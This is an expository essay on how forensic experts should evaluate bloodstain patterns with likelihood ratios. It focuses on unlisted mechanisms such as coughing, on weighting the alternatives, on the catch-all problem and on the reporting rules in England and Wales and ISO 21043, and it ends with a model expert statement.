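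Courts face van Fraassen's problem too. Lazic (2026), in *Relative Plausibility Versus Probabilism*, argues that legal proof is a comparison of explanations and that, for a coherent reasoner, the comparison amounts to posterior odds. In this account, the explanations must exclude one another but need not be exhaustive. Lazic considers prior odds of 1 appropriate in many cases. With those odds, the pattern at z = 8 would make a beating 294 million times as probable as a shooting, which would meet any standard of proof that depended on the ratio alone. The procedure allows more than two explanations, but someone would have to think of the cough before a party could add it.

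A standard that requires a minimum probability gives a different result. Hunt and Mostyn (2019) consider a judge who has three mutually exclusive and exhaustive explanations and gives each a probability below one half. The judge cannot find any of them proved on the balance of probabilities, even if one is clearly more probable than the others. With probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, for instance, the first explanation is the most probable but is still more likely false than true.

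A court may never discuss the missing explanation. *Analyzing the Simonshaven Case With and Without Probabilities* describes a Dutch murder trial in which the prosecution said the defendant had killed the victim, and the defence blamed a robber who had jumped out of the bushes. Nobody at the first trial explicitly discussed the possibility that something else had happened, although it was relevant. Meester (2019), in *The Limits of Bayesian Thinking in Court*, doubts that anyone can analyse a whole case like this one with probabilities, but agrees that Bayesian thinking can help people avoid a false choice between two stories.

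### Reporting the fit beside the ratio

Another reply to van Fraassen is to require that the best explanation also be good enough. For an LR, this would mean reporting a goodness-of-fit check for each proposition alongside the ratio. At z = 8, an expert would report an LR of 294 million in favour of impact over gunshot. The expert would also report that fewer than one impact pattern in a million, and far fewer gunshot patterns, would be so far from the average. A reader would then have good reason to ask what else could have made the stains.

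Supporters of the law of likelihood object that a low probability is not evidence against a hypothesis. Mortera and Dawid (2008), in *Probability and evidence*, note that only the ratio of the two probabilities enters Bayes' rule and that their absolute values are otherwise irrelevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from a child abuse case, in which a prosecutor offers evidence that a couple's child rocks back and forth and that only 3% of children who have not been abused do this. If 3% of abused children also rock, the behaviour is no evidence of abuse, although the first figure alone seems incriminating.

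At Barry George's first trial, the jury heard that innocent contamination was very unlikely, but not that the prosecution's explanation was just as unlikely. An expert who told a jury that a bloodstain pattern "does not fit" a blow could mislead it in the same way.

The next table applies the objection to bloodstains, again using a standard deviation of 1 for every mechanism and a prior of 1% for coughs.

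| z | LR for impact over gunshot | Impact patterns at least as far from their mean | Probability of impact, with coughs included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 13% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 90 | 100% | 0.989 |
| 5.2 | 66,000 | 3% | 0.996 |
| 8 | 294 million | 0.00006% | 0.0002 |

At z = 5.2, a check with a 5% cut-off would reject both impact and gunshot. Yet the probability of impact is 99.6%, higher than at z = 3, where the pattern fits impact perfectly. The check is misleading here because it ignores that the pattern would be even more unusual for a cough than for an impact, and that coughs are rare. The LR is misleading at higher z because it keeps rising even when impact becomes improbable. The probability of impact drops below one half at about z = 6.3, where the LR has reached 1.7 million.

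Absolute probabilities still matter when the list of propositions may be incomplete, even though the objection establishes that a poor fit does not refute a proposition. No explanation can give a finding a probability above 1, so if H gives it a probability p, no rival, however contrived, can have an LR over H greater than 1/p. The man's claimed skill with coins gave ten heads a probability of about 0.35, so no other explanation could have an LR over it greater than about 2.9. The double-headed coin reaches that limit because it makes ten heads certain. Had the probability been 0.9, the limit would have been about 1.1. The better a proposition fits the finding in absolute terms, the less an explanation that nobody has thought of could improve on that fit.

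Densities have no such ceiling, because another mechanism could in theory produce only patterns with a single value of z. But real mechanisms produce varied patterns. If an unlisted mechanism has a normal distribution at least as spread out as that of impact patterns, its density at a given z is at most exp(d²/2) times the impact density, where d is the pattern's distance from the impact mean in impact standard deviations. This limit is 1 at z = 3, 11 at z = 5.2 and about 270,000 at z = 8.

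If all the unlisted mechanisms together have a prior probability of 1% and impact has 49.5%, they need a factor of more than 49.5 to overtake impact. They cannot reach it at z = 5.2, but at z = 8 they easily could. The threshold is at about 2.8 standard deviations, which corresponds to a cut-off of about 0.5% for the check. A sensible cut-off therefore depends on the prior probability of an unlisted mechanism, and there is no special reason to use the customary 5%.

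On this argument, a failed check is a reason to look for other mechanisms. It should not count as evidence against impact until someone can name a particular alternative and say how probable the stains would be under it. No one should combine the result with the LR into a single score, because the LR between the two propositions is the same whether or not both fit badly. How much a pass reassures depends on the features measured, since a cough that happened to produce z = 3 would fit impact perfectly.

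The check can also show that the LR itself is unreliable, and the likelihoodist objection does not apply to this use. The LR of 294 million at z = 8 depends entirely on the far tails of the two normal curves. Suppose the true distributions were Student's t distributions with four degrees of freedom, centred on the same means and with the same scale of 1. These look much like normal curves near the centre but have heavier tails, and a study with fifty patterns per mechanism could easily miss the difference. The LR for impact over gunshot at z = 8 would then be about 8.

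## How can "some other mechanism" be one of the propositions?

An LR for impact over gunshot leaves out coughing, and the obvious remedy is to widen the alternative to "some other mechanism". There is also a legal reason to widen it, because the defence does not have to commit to an explanation. Buckleton, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *When evaluating DNA evidence within a likelihood ratio framework*, hold that the defence is entitled to every proposition consistent with the defendant's innocence. But to give a pattern a probability under "some other mechanism", someone has to list the mechanisms it covers and decide how probable each is relative to the others.

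### Averaging over the alternatives

In an appendix, Zou and Stern derive the LR for one mechanism against several. Suppose that H₁ to H_K are K mechanisms, no two of which can both be true. The LR for H₁ against the rest is

LR = P(E | H₁) ÷ P(E | H₂ or … or H_K).

By the definition of conditional probability, the denominator equals

P(E and (H₂ or … or H_K)) ÷ P(H₂ or … or H_K).

Because the mechanisms exclude one another, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their separate probabilities. The denominator is therefore

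Σ P(E and Hᵢ) ÷ Σ P(Hᵢ) = Σ P(E | Hᵢ) P(Hᵢ) ÷ Σ P(Hᵢ),

where each sum runs from 2 to K. Writing wᵢ for P(Hᵢ) divided by the sum of the priors of H₂ to H_K gives

LR = P(E | H₁) ÷ Σ wᵢ P(E | Hᵢ).

So the denominator is an average of the probabilities of the pattern under the alternatives, and the weights are their prior probabilities relative to one another. The prior probability of H₁ does not appear. (Buckleton and colleagues use the same formula for DNA and call the result a Bayes factor.)

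In the one-feature example, gunshot, impact and cough patterns have mean z values of 0, 3 and 8. Suppose the alternative to impact is "gunshot or coughing", with a weight of 0.99 on gunshot and 0.01 on coughing. With the earlier densities for z = 8, the LR is

3.7 × 10⁻⁶ ÷ (0.99 × 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ + 0.01 × 1) ≈ 1/2,700.

When gunshot is the only alternative, the LR is 294 million in favour of impact. Adding a mechanism that makes up one hundredth of the alternative changes it to 2,700 to 1 against impact. The table gives the LR for other weights and patterns.

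| z | LR with a weight of 0.001 on coughing | LR with a weight of 0.01 | LR with a weight of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90 | 91 | 100 |
| 5.5 | 990 | 100 | 10 |
| 8 | 1/270 | 1/2,700 | 1/27,000 |

At z = 8, the LR favours impact only if the weight on coughing is below about 4 in a million. Near the impact mean, at z = 3, the weight hardly matters, because a cough would almost never produce such a pattern. The LR rises slightly as the weight on coughing increases, because that weight is taken from gunshot, which explains the pattern poorly but better than coughing does.

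The pattern at z = 5.5 is halfway between the means for impact and coughing, so the two densities are equal and the LR is roughly 1 divided by the weight given to coughing in the alternative. All three LRs in that row favour impact, but an expert who reported the LR of 100 would mostly be reporting an assumption that coughs make up 1% of the alternative.

Buckleton and colleagues note that one can drop very small terms from the sum without changing the LR's order of magnitude. The whole product wᵢ P(E | Hᵢ) has to be small, so a small weight is not enough. Their example is the possibility that a suspect's brother left the DNA. Suppose a profile covers ten sites, with two variants at each, and every variant has a population frequency of 10%. By the formulas they use, an unrelated person would match with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁷ and a brother with a probability of about 7 in a million.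 Ignoring the brother gives an LR of about 10¹⁷ for the suspect. Giving the brother a weight of 0.001 lowers the LR to about 140 million, and testing more sites would raise it much more slowly than if the brother were ignored, because brothers share so much DNA.

A DNA expert knows how often brothers match before looking at any profile, but nobody can tell whether the coughing term for a bloodstain pattern is negligible without a model of the stains that coughing produces.

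### Who sets the weights

The weights are prior probabilities, which forensic scientists usually leave to the court. But Buckleton and colleagues accept that in most cases scientists will have to assign the weights themselves and disclose them. They add that scientists already assign weights without saying so, usually by giving 0 to a proposition they leave out and 1 to the one they consider. On this view, an expert who compares impact only with gunshot has given coughing a weight of 0 rather than leaving it for the jury to consider. At z = 8, a weight of 0 is the choice most favourable to impact.

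The expert does not need an opinion on whether there was a beating, because the prior for H₁ drops out of the formula. But the weights depend on the facts of the case, and the jury has to decide some of those facts. A pathologist can say whether there was blood in the victim's airways, which affects the weight on coughing. In the Camm case, with an alternative such as "transfer or coughing", the weight on transfer would have depended partly on whether jurors believed that David Camm had reached over his daughter to lift out his son.

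For DNA, an expert with no other information can base some weights on population figures, such as the share of each ethnic group in the region. No such figures exist for bloodstains, so an expert might reasonably defend any weight on coughing between 0.001 and 0.1. At z = 8, the LR varies by a factor of 100 across that range.

The analyst also has to weight the alternatives without taking the pattern into account. If the analyst raises the weight on coughing after seeing air bubbles in the stains, and the features include a count of bubble rings, the analysis counts the bubbles twice.

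### Data for every mechanism on the list

Zou and Stern point out that, however many mechanisms are compared, the probability of the pattern under each one remains "the key calculation". They think this would need a much larger data set than theirs, with representative patterns from every mechanism. They also expect useful features to become harder to design as the number of mechanisms grows.

With two features, a normal distribution has five parameters per mechanism (two means, two variances and a covariance), so six mechanisms would need 30. Estimating these seems feasible with a few hundred patterns. The 48 features that Li and Shen used would need 1,224 parameters per mechanism.

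A model must also use the same features for every mechanism, because the LR compares the probabilities of the same findings under each proposition. This is a problem for transfer because a smear contains few clean ellipses, so Zou and Stern's program might discard many of the patterns that look most like transfer. To include them, the model would have to estimate how often each mechanism leaves a pattern that the program cannot measure, and treat that outcome as a finding.

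Poor data on one alternative matters most when that alternative dominates the average. If the true mean for coughs were 10 instead of 8, the density at z = 8 would be about seven times lower. With a weight of 0.01 on coughing, the LR against impact would fall from 2,700 to about 360. The LR would still favour the same proposition, so in this example a rough model of coughing is far better than none.

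### Mechanisms nobody has listed

A list of mechanisms, however long, covers only the mechanisms on it. The proposition "gunshot or coughing" is limited in the same way as an "other" category trained only on drips. Covering every possible cause would require a last entry, "none of the above", which philosophers call the catch-all. The formula then requires the probability of the pattern given that its cause is not on the list, and, as with the negation of Einstein's theory, there is no way to calculate it. Sober (2012), in *Elliott Sober Responds on Foundations of Simplicity*, argues that this difficulty affects statistical tests of a hypothesis against its negation as well as Bayesian methods.

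In a discussion published in 1962, part of which appears in *G.A. Barnard* (2017), statisticians disagreed about how serious this is. Leonard Savage thought that one could always complete a list of hypotheses by adding "something else". He admitted that the probability of the data under it would be vague, but thought this workable if one could honestly believe that "something else" was rather improbable. George Barnard asked how probable it was that a penny would land heads given "something else". Dennis Lindley was content to set aside a small probability, ε, for new hypotheses and to treat all other results as conditional on the existing list. Barnard replied that the choice of letter had "an emotional significance", since ε usually stands for a small number and this probability could be anything up to 1.

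At z = 8, coughing ended up with nearly all the probability even though it was rather improbable beforehand, at 1%, which suggests that Savage's condition is too weak. The catch-all needs to be improbable enough to make up for how badly the listed mechanisms explain the pattern. Lindley's position is sound as long as everyone remembers that the result is conditional on the list. Egon Pearson, who was also there, suggested that people know this at the start but forget it when they come to the answer, which might also happen in a jury room.

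Wesley Salmon called the probability of evidence under the catch-all "utterly intractable", because working it out would mean predicting the future history of science (quoted in Rowbottom, *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives*). He proposed comparing only the theories people have thought of. Rowbottom objects, much as van Fraassen did, that the best of the known theories may still be far from the truth.

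Rowbottom also shows that a new alternative can change how people read the evidence. He imagines archaeologists who find pictures of ducks in the temples and graves of an ancient people and conclude that ducks were sacred to them. Then someone discovers the remains of an unknown animal, the rabbit, and the pictures fit rabbits just as well. Similarly, a bloodstain with a hole in it, which Li and Shen's program discards, might become important evidence once someone suggests a cough. Adding coughing to the list would then mean measuring different features of the image as well as choosing a new weight.

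In 2006 the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives to their theories. Ruhmkorff (2011) explains in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* that the argument concerns eliminative inference, in which one accepts a theory after ruling out all its known rivals. This works only if the theories considered include all the plausible ones. Stanford's main cases come from the study of heredity. Darwin, for example, assumed that parents' features directly produced those of their offspring, and did not consider that the two might resemble each other because of a common cause, the genetic material. Stanford concluded that today's fundamental theories probably have plausible rivals that nobody has yet conceived.

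Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith replied in 2008 that these were failures of individuals, and that a scientific community with more people and more time can find what one person overlooked. Ruhmkorff adds that Stanford's sample is biased because it consists of theories that scientists later discarded for something new, so a missed alternative was to be expected in every case. As Ruhmkorff puts it, showing that people are bad at spotting tigers does not show that there are always tigers about. But a later paper, *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*, leaves defenders of current theories to provide evidence that there are probably no plausible alternatives left to conceive.

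Stanford's doubts were about theories of remote parts of nature, and the ways blood can leave a body are not remote. The mechanism missing from a bloodstain LR will usually be one that every analyst knows but nobody has collected data on, such as coughing. The harder cases are unusual sequences of ordinary events, such as the blood that ran through a kitchen floor into the basement in the study by Hicklin and colleagues. The reply about communities helps here, because a second analyst or a defence expert may think of what the first analyst missed, although analysts often share the same mistakes.

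The philosopher Deborah Mayo, whose blog carried Sober's comment, replies that scientists do not test a large theory all at once. They ask one narrow question at a time, and the answers to that question can cover every possibility. A bloodstain analyst could likewise ask whether the blood flew to the surface or reached it by contact, which seems to leave out only "both". But "flew" includes gunshots, blows, coughs and whatever else throws blood through the air. For an LR, the probability of the pattern under "flew" is therefore still an average over mechanisms, which needs weights.

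### What a reader can conclude from each kind of report

An expert who does not want to choose weights can report a separate LR for each pair of mechanisms. At z = 8 the LR is 294 million for impact over gunshot, 268,000 for coughing over impact and 79 trillion for coughing over gunshot. The last is the product of the other two, so an expert comparing K mechanisms needs to report only K − 1 of these LRs. Here they show that coughing explains the pattern best of the three.

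A reader who has weights can also combine the pairwise LRs, but has to average their reciprocals:

1/LR = Σ wᵢ ÷ LRᵢ,

where LRᵢ is the LR for H₁ over Hᵢ. Averaging the LRs themselves, with a weight of 0.01 on coughing, would give 291 million in favour of impact instead of 2,700 to 1 against it.

Sometimes no weights are necessary, because the combined LR always lies between the smallest and largest pairwise LRs. At z = 3 the LR for impact is 90 against gunshot and 268,000 against coughing, so it is at least 90 against any mixture of the two. At z = 8 one of these pairwise LRs is above 1 and the other is below 1, so whether the combined LR supports impact depends on the weights.

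Buckleton and colleagues prefer to give the court one LR for each person whose DNA is in question. In their example, a mixed DNA stain on a hat gives one man an LR of 0 if two people contributed and 10,000 if three did. Combining the two possibilities gives about 7,000. If the scientist cannot tell which LR is relevant, they doubt that a jury can, and they expect that a court would adopt the lower one. They also fear that people who see several LRs will choose the propositions to suit the number. They compare this to a university restaurant where students pay less than staff, but a diner cannot look for the lowest price and then decide to be a student. This is a good argument for a single LR when the weights have some basis. For a bloodstain pattern at z = 5.5, a single LR would hide how it was reached, because its value would depend almost entirely on the weight.

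A table of the pattern's density under every mechanism lets the reader calculate all the pairwise LRs and also shows the absolute size of the densities, which a ratio loses. If the densities are very low under every mechanism, the list may be incomplete. The table needs a goodness-of-fit check as well, because a density depends on the units of measurement. Measuring stain area in square millimetres instead of square centimetres makes every density 100 times smaller and leaves the LRs unchanged.

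Reporting the LR over a range of weights shows whether a conclusion depends on them. If only one mechanism's weight is in doubt, the expert can state the weight at which the LR equals 1. For example, a juror told that the stains favour impact only if coughing has a weight below 4 in a million does not need to settle on a weight. Such a summary is harder to give for a long list of mechanisms with several doubtful weights.

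None of these reports covers a mechanism missing from the list. To allow for one, an expert could state a reserve, a prior probability set aside for unlisted mechanisms. The reserve can limit a posterior probability but does not determine one by itself. Suppose the reserve is 1%, gunshot, impact and coughing share the other 99% in the earlier proportions, and any unlisted mechanism has a normal distribution at least as spread out as theirs. The worst case for the listed mechanisms is then an unlisted one with the same spread and a mean equal to the observed z.

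| z | Most probable listed mechanism | Its probability with no reserve | Its lowest probability with a 1% reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Impact | 0.989 | 0.969 |
| 5.5 | Impact | 0.980 | 0.67 |
| 8 | Cough | 0.9998 | 0.50 |

At z = 3 the reserve makes little difference. At z = 8 an unforeseen mechanism could be as probable as a cough, but only if it produced exactly this kind of pattern. If the expert had listed only gunshot and impact, a 1% reserve would have left the probability of impact anywhere between 0.02% and almost 100%. With an interval that wide, the stains cannot settle the question until someone suggests another mechanism.

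When someone names a new mechanism, its prior comes out of the probability reserved for "some other mechanism". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* describes the same step for a newly discovered disease, which doctors split off from the old catch-all, leaving a smaller one. If the reserve was 2% and half of it goes to coughing, gunshot and impact keep their priors and the LR between them does not change. Without a reserve, the new mechanism's prior must come from the old mechanisms. *Reasonable Doubt and Alternative Hypotheses* (Hahn and Hartmann, 2020) examines how learning of a possible alternative can change a person's belief in a suspect's guilt, with no new evidence.

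The size of the reserve is a matter of judgement, but it need not be arbitrary. Jellema (2023), in *Reasonable Doubt, Robust Evidential Probability and the Unknown*, argues that proof beyond reasonable doubt requires sufficient certainty that nothing relevant has been missed, and that one guide to this is how detailed the hypotheses are. For example, if the proposed explanation is that the victim coughed while lying against the wall, investigators can check whether the height of the stains and the state of the airways are consistent with it. If several explanations this specific have failed such checks and one has passed, a small reserve is easier to defend than if the expert compared only two labels without such detail.

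### The same list in a classifier

A classifier with the same list, the same densities and explicit priors would give a reader the same information. With priors of 0.495 for gunshot, 0.495 for impact and 0.01 for coughing, its posterior probability for impact at z = 8 is 0.00018. Dividing the posterior odds on impact, about 1 to 5,400, by the prior odds, 0.495 to 0.505, gives an LR of about 1/5,300 for impact against "gunshot or coughing". The formula for several mechanisms gives the same answer, because it assigns coughing a weight of 0.01 ÷ 0.505, or about 0.02.

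The error at z = 8 came from leaving coughing off the list. A classifier trained on all three mechanisms would have labelled the pattern "cough", while an LR comparing only impact with gunshot would still favour impact by 294 million to one. The LR framework makes it easier to change the weights afterwards, and a classifier that outputs only its top category discards most of this information. But both methods depend on which mechanisms are listed. If a fourth, unlisted mechanism produced a pattern at z = 13, both would favour coughing, just as both favoured impact for the cough at z = 8.

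## How should the result be reported to investigators and courts?

The harm from leaving a mechanism out of the trained categories depends partly on when someone reads the result. Detectives who read "impact pattern" on the first day of an inquiry can still learn from the pathologist that the victim had blood in the airways and could have coughed it out, but jurors who hear the same result at trial may never learn of that possibility.

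### Finding explanations and weighing them

The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for England and Wales, separates investigative opinions from evaluative ones. In an investigative opinion, the expert starts from the stains and offers a range of explanations for them. The Regulator wants experts to make clear that such an opinion does not measure how strongly the stains support any explanation. For an evaluative opinion, the expert takes at least one pair of propositions and compares how probable the stains would be under each proposition, normally as an LR.

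A classifier can help an investigation. If it labels a pattern "impact", police might look for a blunt weapon, and a wasted search does fairly little harm. But the label can also do lasting damage, because early explanations influence which propositions an expert later evaluates. Once everyone accepts that there was a blow, the trial may focus on who struck it, without anyone asking whether the victim coughed up the blood. It would be better for the program to list every mechanism it cannot reject, with "none of these" as a possible result, and for the analyst to write down the candidates before seeing that list. In the test by Laber and colleagues, a misleading case story nearly doubled analysts' error rate on hard surfaces, and a misleading label from a program might have a similar effect.

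A category reported on its own is much harder to justify at trial. The Regulator defines a categorical opinion as a judgement that one explanation is true and that the findings would be impossible under any alternative. Experts should keep such opinions for questions about what a material is or where it came from, although they can sometimes exclude an activity. The Regulator counts the formation of a blood pattern as an activity, so the guidance does not allow the opinion "this is a gunshot pattern", whether an analyst or a program reached it.

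The label can still serve as evidence if the expert reports how often the program produces it. A program with 93% accuracy on both gunshots and blows would label 93% of gunshot patterns and 7% of blow patterns "gunshot". That label would have an LR of about 13 for a gunshot over a blow. Its LR for a gunshot over a cough would be unknown until someone tested the program on coughs. Filiatrault (2025), in *Recherche exploratoire*, similarly calculated LRs for human analysts' classifications of individual patterns, using data from the photographic test by Hicklin and colleagues.

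### "Consistent with"

Analysts often tell a court that stains are "consistent with" an allegation, as Rodney Englert did at David Camm's third trial. According to Attinger and colleagues, they generally do so without weighing the strength of their observations. Ian Evett and his co-authors objected that the phrase "lays one open to the criticism of partiality" and, even at best, does not convey the weight of the evidence.

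An expert who calls stains "consistent with" a blow means that a blow could plausibly have produced them. This describes only the numerator of the LR. In the one-feature example, a pattern at z = 1.5 is consistent with both a gunshot and a blow, so an expert for the prosecution could truthfully mention only the gunshot. In effect, "consistent with" reports that one mechanism passed a goodness-of-fit check with no stated cut-off. That can be useful in an investigation if the analyst applies the same check to every mechanism and lists all that pass.

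American standards do little to discourage the phrase "consistent with". Attinger and colleagues note that ANSI/ASB 031, the 2020 standard on writing bloodstain reports, covers the format of a report but not how to assess the findings. They also cite criticism that ANSI/ASB 072, a companion standard on validation, is vague and unfit for its purpose. A widely used textbook recommends experiments to show that stains are "consistent" with a beating or a swung object, and does not mention likelihood ratios. The AAFS Standards Board's draft standard on methodology would improve on this by making analysts record every mechanism they cannot exclude, but that list would not show a jury how strongly the stains support one mechanism over another.

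### Why analysts rarely calculate a likelihood ratio

Attinger and colleagues say likelihood ratios are scarce partly because bloodstain questions concern activities, so collecting data requires experiments that reproduce each activity. The category "spatter" alone covers spitting blood, stepping in a pool of blood, snapping bloody fingers and shooting someone, and each of these can happen at many speeds and angles.

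The physics is also incomplete. The equations for flowing blood are nonlinear, so extrapolating linearly from a laboratory experiment to a crime scene can produce large errors of unknown size. Before the drops dry, viscosity can also erase information about how the blood started moving. If two mechanisms leave the same stains as a result, better statistics cannot distinguish them. Few collections of patterns are public, and analysts rely heavily on remembered cases that other experts cannot inspect.

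Attinger and colleagues propose more research on fluid dynamics, a culture of sharing data, and training material on likelihood ratios and the statistics behind them. Sharing data seems the most urgent of the three for the problem of missing mechanisms. They propose including casework data, which could show how often people have blood on their clothes for reasons unrelated to a crime.

### Working through a case

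*Bloodstain pattern analysis & Bayes* (Meijrink, van der Scheer and Kokshoorn, 2023) applies the evaluative approach to a case from the Netherlands Forensic Institute. The framework combines Bayesian reasoning with a hierarchy of propositions, which separates questions about the source of a trace from questions about activities and offences. It also includes a case assessment model, in which the expert works out what the possible findings would mean before the examination. Meijrink and colleagues argue that the framework makes the reasoning and assumptions behind an opinion visible and reduces some of the risk of cognitive bias. The approach is still developing in the Netherlands. CLHC's *Possibilities and limitations of activity level reporting in bloodstain pattern analysis*, a research project involving the institute, lists the Dutch court-expert register's standards for the field as not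 yet published.

An assault case in *Understanding DNA results within the case context* illustrates the steps. Three men approached Mr G in the street, and one of them punched him to the ground and kicked him in the head and chest. Police arrested Mr T within eight hours, and the laboratory found a single bloodstain on his jeans with a DNA profile matching Mr G's. Mr T said he was one of the three but had not attacked or touched Mr G.

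The propositions are therefore that Mr T punched and kicked Mr G, and that he was nearby while someone else did. The DNA match does little to distinguish them, because both could explain how Mr G's blood got on the jeans. The number and arrangement of the stains might distinguish them better. Before examining the jeans, the expert lists the possible findings and gives each a probability under each proposition. The numbers in the table are invented, and the last column adds a third possibility, that Mr T was never there.

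| Mr G's blood on the jeans | Probability if Mr T attacked him | Probability if Mr T stood close by | Probability if Mr T was not there |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.9989 |
| One or a few small stains | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.001 |
| Many stains | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.0001 |

Finding many stains would favour attacking over standing close by with an LR of 10, finding no blood would favour standing close by with an LR of about 3, and finding one or a few stains would have an LR of 1. With these numbers, the examination is worth doing, but the stain the laboratory found would not help to decide between the two accounts. If every possible finding had an LR near 1, the expert should tell whoever commissioned the work that the method may be unable to address the issue. In a real case, the probabilities should come from published data where possible, and an expert who relies on experience instead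 should disclose it.

Choosing the propositions first also stops the expert from tailoring them to the result. For this reason, the Forensic Science Regulator's *Development of Evaluative Opinions* (2021) barred changes to the propositions or probabilities unless the key issue or the background information changed. This rule is awkward when the stains fit neither proposition. The Regulator's 2026 guidance tells experts to reconsider the propositions if the probabilities are very low under both, but this advice concerns the assessment before the examination. Low probability alone is also a poor reason to reconsider them, because any sufficiently detailed description of a pattern is improbable under every mechanism.

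An expert who discovers afterwards that neither explanation fits well could report the original LR along with the poor fit, and treat the search for another mechanism as a new investigative question. If someone then suggests that a cough produced the pattern, the expert can evaluate that explanation separately and disclose that it was proposed after the examination. This still guards against tailoring explanations to the pattern, and the court does not have to choose between two bad ones.

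### When the defence is silent or changes its account

If a defendant gives no account, Attinger and colleagues would present the stains in an investigative report, because an LR needs a second proposition. In the 2026 guidance, the Regulator generally prefers that the expert adopt a substitute proposition, provided there is enough information about the case. The expert should state in the report that the substitute did not come from the defendant, and offer to revisit the evaluation if the defence supplies its own. If there is no suitable alternative, the expert can explain that no meaningful evaluation is possible. The Regulator advises against saying "consistent with" in this situation, because the findings may be just as consistent with another account.

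The Regulator warns that substituting a simple negation, that the defendant did not do it, may tend to maximise the LR. In the invented example, suppose Mr T had said nothing and the expert had assumed that he was not there. One or a few stains would then have an LR of 300 for the attack. If Mr T later said that he stood close by, the LR would fall to 1, although nothing about the jeans had changed. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Code of Practice* (2025) requires laboratories to have a process for revising conclusions when new information arrives, even at court.

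An expert can also guard against a misleading LR before the defence gives its account. *A Review of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems*, which concerns DNA, describes the view that a scientist without guidance from the defence should choose a reasonable alternative that fits its best case and comes close to covering every possibility. In Mr T's case, an expert could have reported both LRs from the start: 300 if the alternative is that he was absent, and 1 if the alternative is that he was standing nearby. Jurors would then not have first heard a high LR that later evidence made irrelevant.

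### The rules in late 2026

The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes' 2015 guideline recommends LRs for evaluating evidence in court and, according to Attinger and colleagues, advises experts to express them numerically. The newer international standard, ISO 21043-4 (*Forensic sciences*, Part 4, 2025), applies to all forensic disciplines and covers opinions from human judgement as well as those from statistical models. *A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences* (2025) calls the LR framework the logically correct one for interpreting evidence.

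ISO exempts observations from interpretation when they answer the question directly, such as the identification of a chemical by a sufficiently selective method. A classifier that can only output "gunshot" or "blow" is not selective enough to identify either when a cough could also have caused the pattern, so its label still needs interpretation.

England and Wales do not currently require ISO 21043. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Interpretation Specialist Group (SG) Meeting* (2026) records that the drafters kept the 2026 guidance broadly compatible with the standard but deliberately departed from it in places. In January 2026 they were still working on separate guidance for individual disciplines.

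The Regulator's 2021 document on evaluative opinions expressly covered blood pattern analysis, and Attinger and colleagues described it as setting a compliance date of October 2026. The date was only an aim, which the Regulator intended to implement through later notices. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Interpretation Specialist Group Minutes* (2023) record that by September 2023 the document counted as non-statutory guidance and a statutory replacement was being prepared. That replacement, the 2026 guidance, does not repeat the date, so October 2026 seems to have passed without becoming a binding deadline.

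The binding rules are in the Code of Practice. Experts who give evaluative opinions must identify the propositions each side has put forward and generally consider them in mutually exclusive pairs. The relevant section does not require the pairs to be exhaustive. It does require reports to disclose statistical models, assumptions and sources of data, but its wording ties this disclosure to activities that need accreditation. The Forensic Science Regulator's *IESG Minutes* (2025) note that bloodstain pattern analysis did not need accreditation, so it is unclear how far the disclosure rules bind its analysts. The 2026 guidance calls for similar openness from everyone whose work falls under the Code.

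The Forensic Science Regulator's *Bloodstain pattern analysis* (2025) gives more specific advice. It recommends that reports give the basis and limitations of an opinion and identify any information that would alter the opinion if it changed. It also recommends that experts be trained to test the hypotheses of both sides "and other viable mechanisms". The mention of other mechanisms is the closest these rules come to addressing a pattern that neither side has explained correctly.

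### What readers may take from the wording

The Regulator worries that jurors may read a number as more precise than the expert intended, and may also misunderstand words. When data are limited, the 2026 guidance therefore asks for an order of magnitude with a phrase from a fixed scale, and recommends showing the whole scale. An LR of about 3 to 10 means the observations are "slightly more probable" under one proposition than the other, and an LR in the hundreds means "much more probable". The Regulator considers an LR above 1,000 unlikely for a single observation without a relevant, high-quality data set.

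A scale cannot show whether the list of propositions is complete. For LRs between 1 and 3, the suggested wording is that the observations "do not assist in addressing which of the two propositions is true". A reader could easily infer that one of them must be true. The standard disclaimer for evaluative reports explains that an LR does not make one proposition more likely than the other, but not that both may be false. The Regulator attaches a warning to investigative opinions that explanations nobody considered may be possible, and evaluative reports need that warning at least as much.

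Researchers could test whether readers make this mistake by giving two groups of mock jurors the same LR for gunshot over transfer, then asking one group how probable a gunshot is and the other how probable transfer is. If the average answers added up to about 100%, the jurors would have assigned little probability to any other cause. Asking them directly about "something else" would alert them to other causes. The researchers could then add a sentence saying that both propositions may be false and see whether the total falls. On the broader question of how to communicate LRs, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology plans to use a workshop described in NIST (2025) to inform a scientific review of LRs and verbal scales.

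Knowing that a computer was involved may also affect how readers respond to a result. OSAC's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Bloodstain Pattern Analysis* (2025), from the US committees that develop forensic standards, calls for research on pattern classification by AI and on how disclosing its use affects a report's readers. The committees gave this research medium priority. A useful study would test whether "the program identified a gunshot pattern" sounds more certain to jurors than the same conclusion from an analyst.

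### A model statement

The following statement is about an imaginary pattern on a painted wall. The test results are from Zou and Stern's spherical features, but the figures for the fit are invented.

> I compared two explanations for the stains, a gunshot and a blow with a blunt object. The stains are slightly more probable if a gunshot caused them than if a blow did. The program I used gave a likelihood ratio above 2. In a test, it did so for 39 of 52 gunshot patterns and 5 of 59 blow patterns, or about nine times as often for gunshots. Those were laboratory patterns in pig's blood, mostly on smooth board, and may not represent this wall well. The pattern is not unusual for either mechanism. About 30% of the gunshot patterns and 12% of the blow patterns were at least as far from the average for their kind as this one is. I did not consider coughing, cast-off or transfer, because I had no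 comparable data. One of these may have caused the stains, in which case both explanations are wrong. My result is not the probability that there was a gunshot.

The statement uses the ratio of nine from the test, even if the program calculated a much larger likelihood ratio. An expert who can rule out one of the omitted mechanisms should explain why.

If the pattern fitted badly, the expert would have to change the sentence about fit, perhaps to state that none of the 52 gunshot patterns or 59 blow patterns was as far from its group's average as this one, and that investigators should look for another cause before anyone relies on the comparison. This sentence should come immediately after the LR so that readers who stop early still see it.
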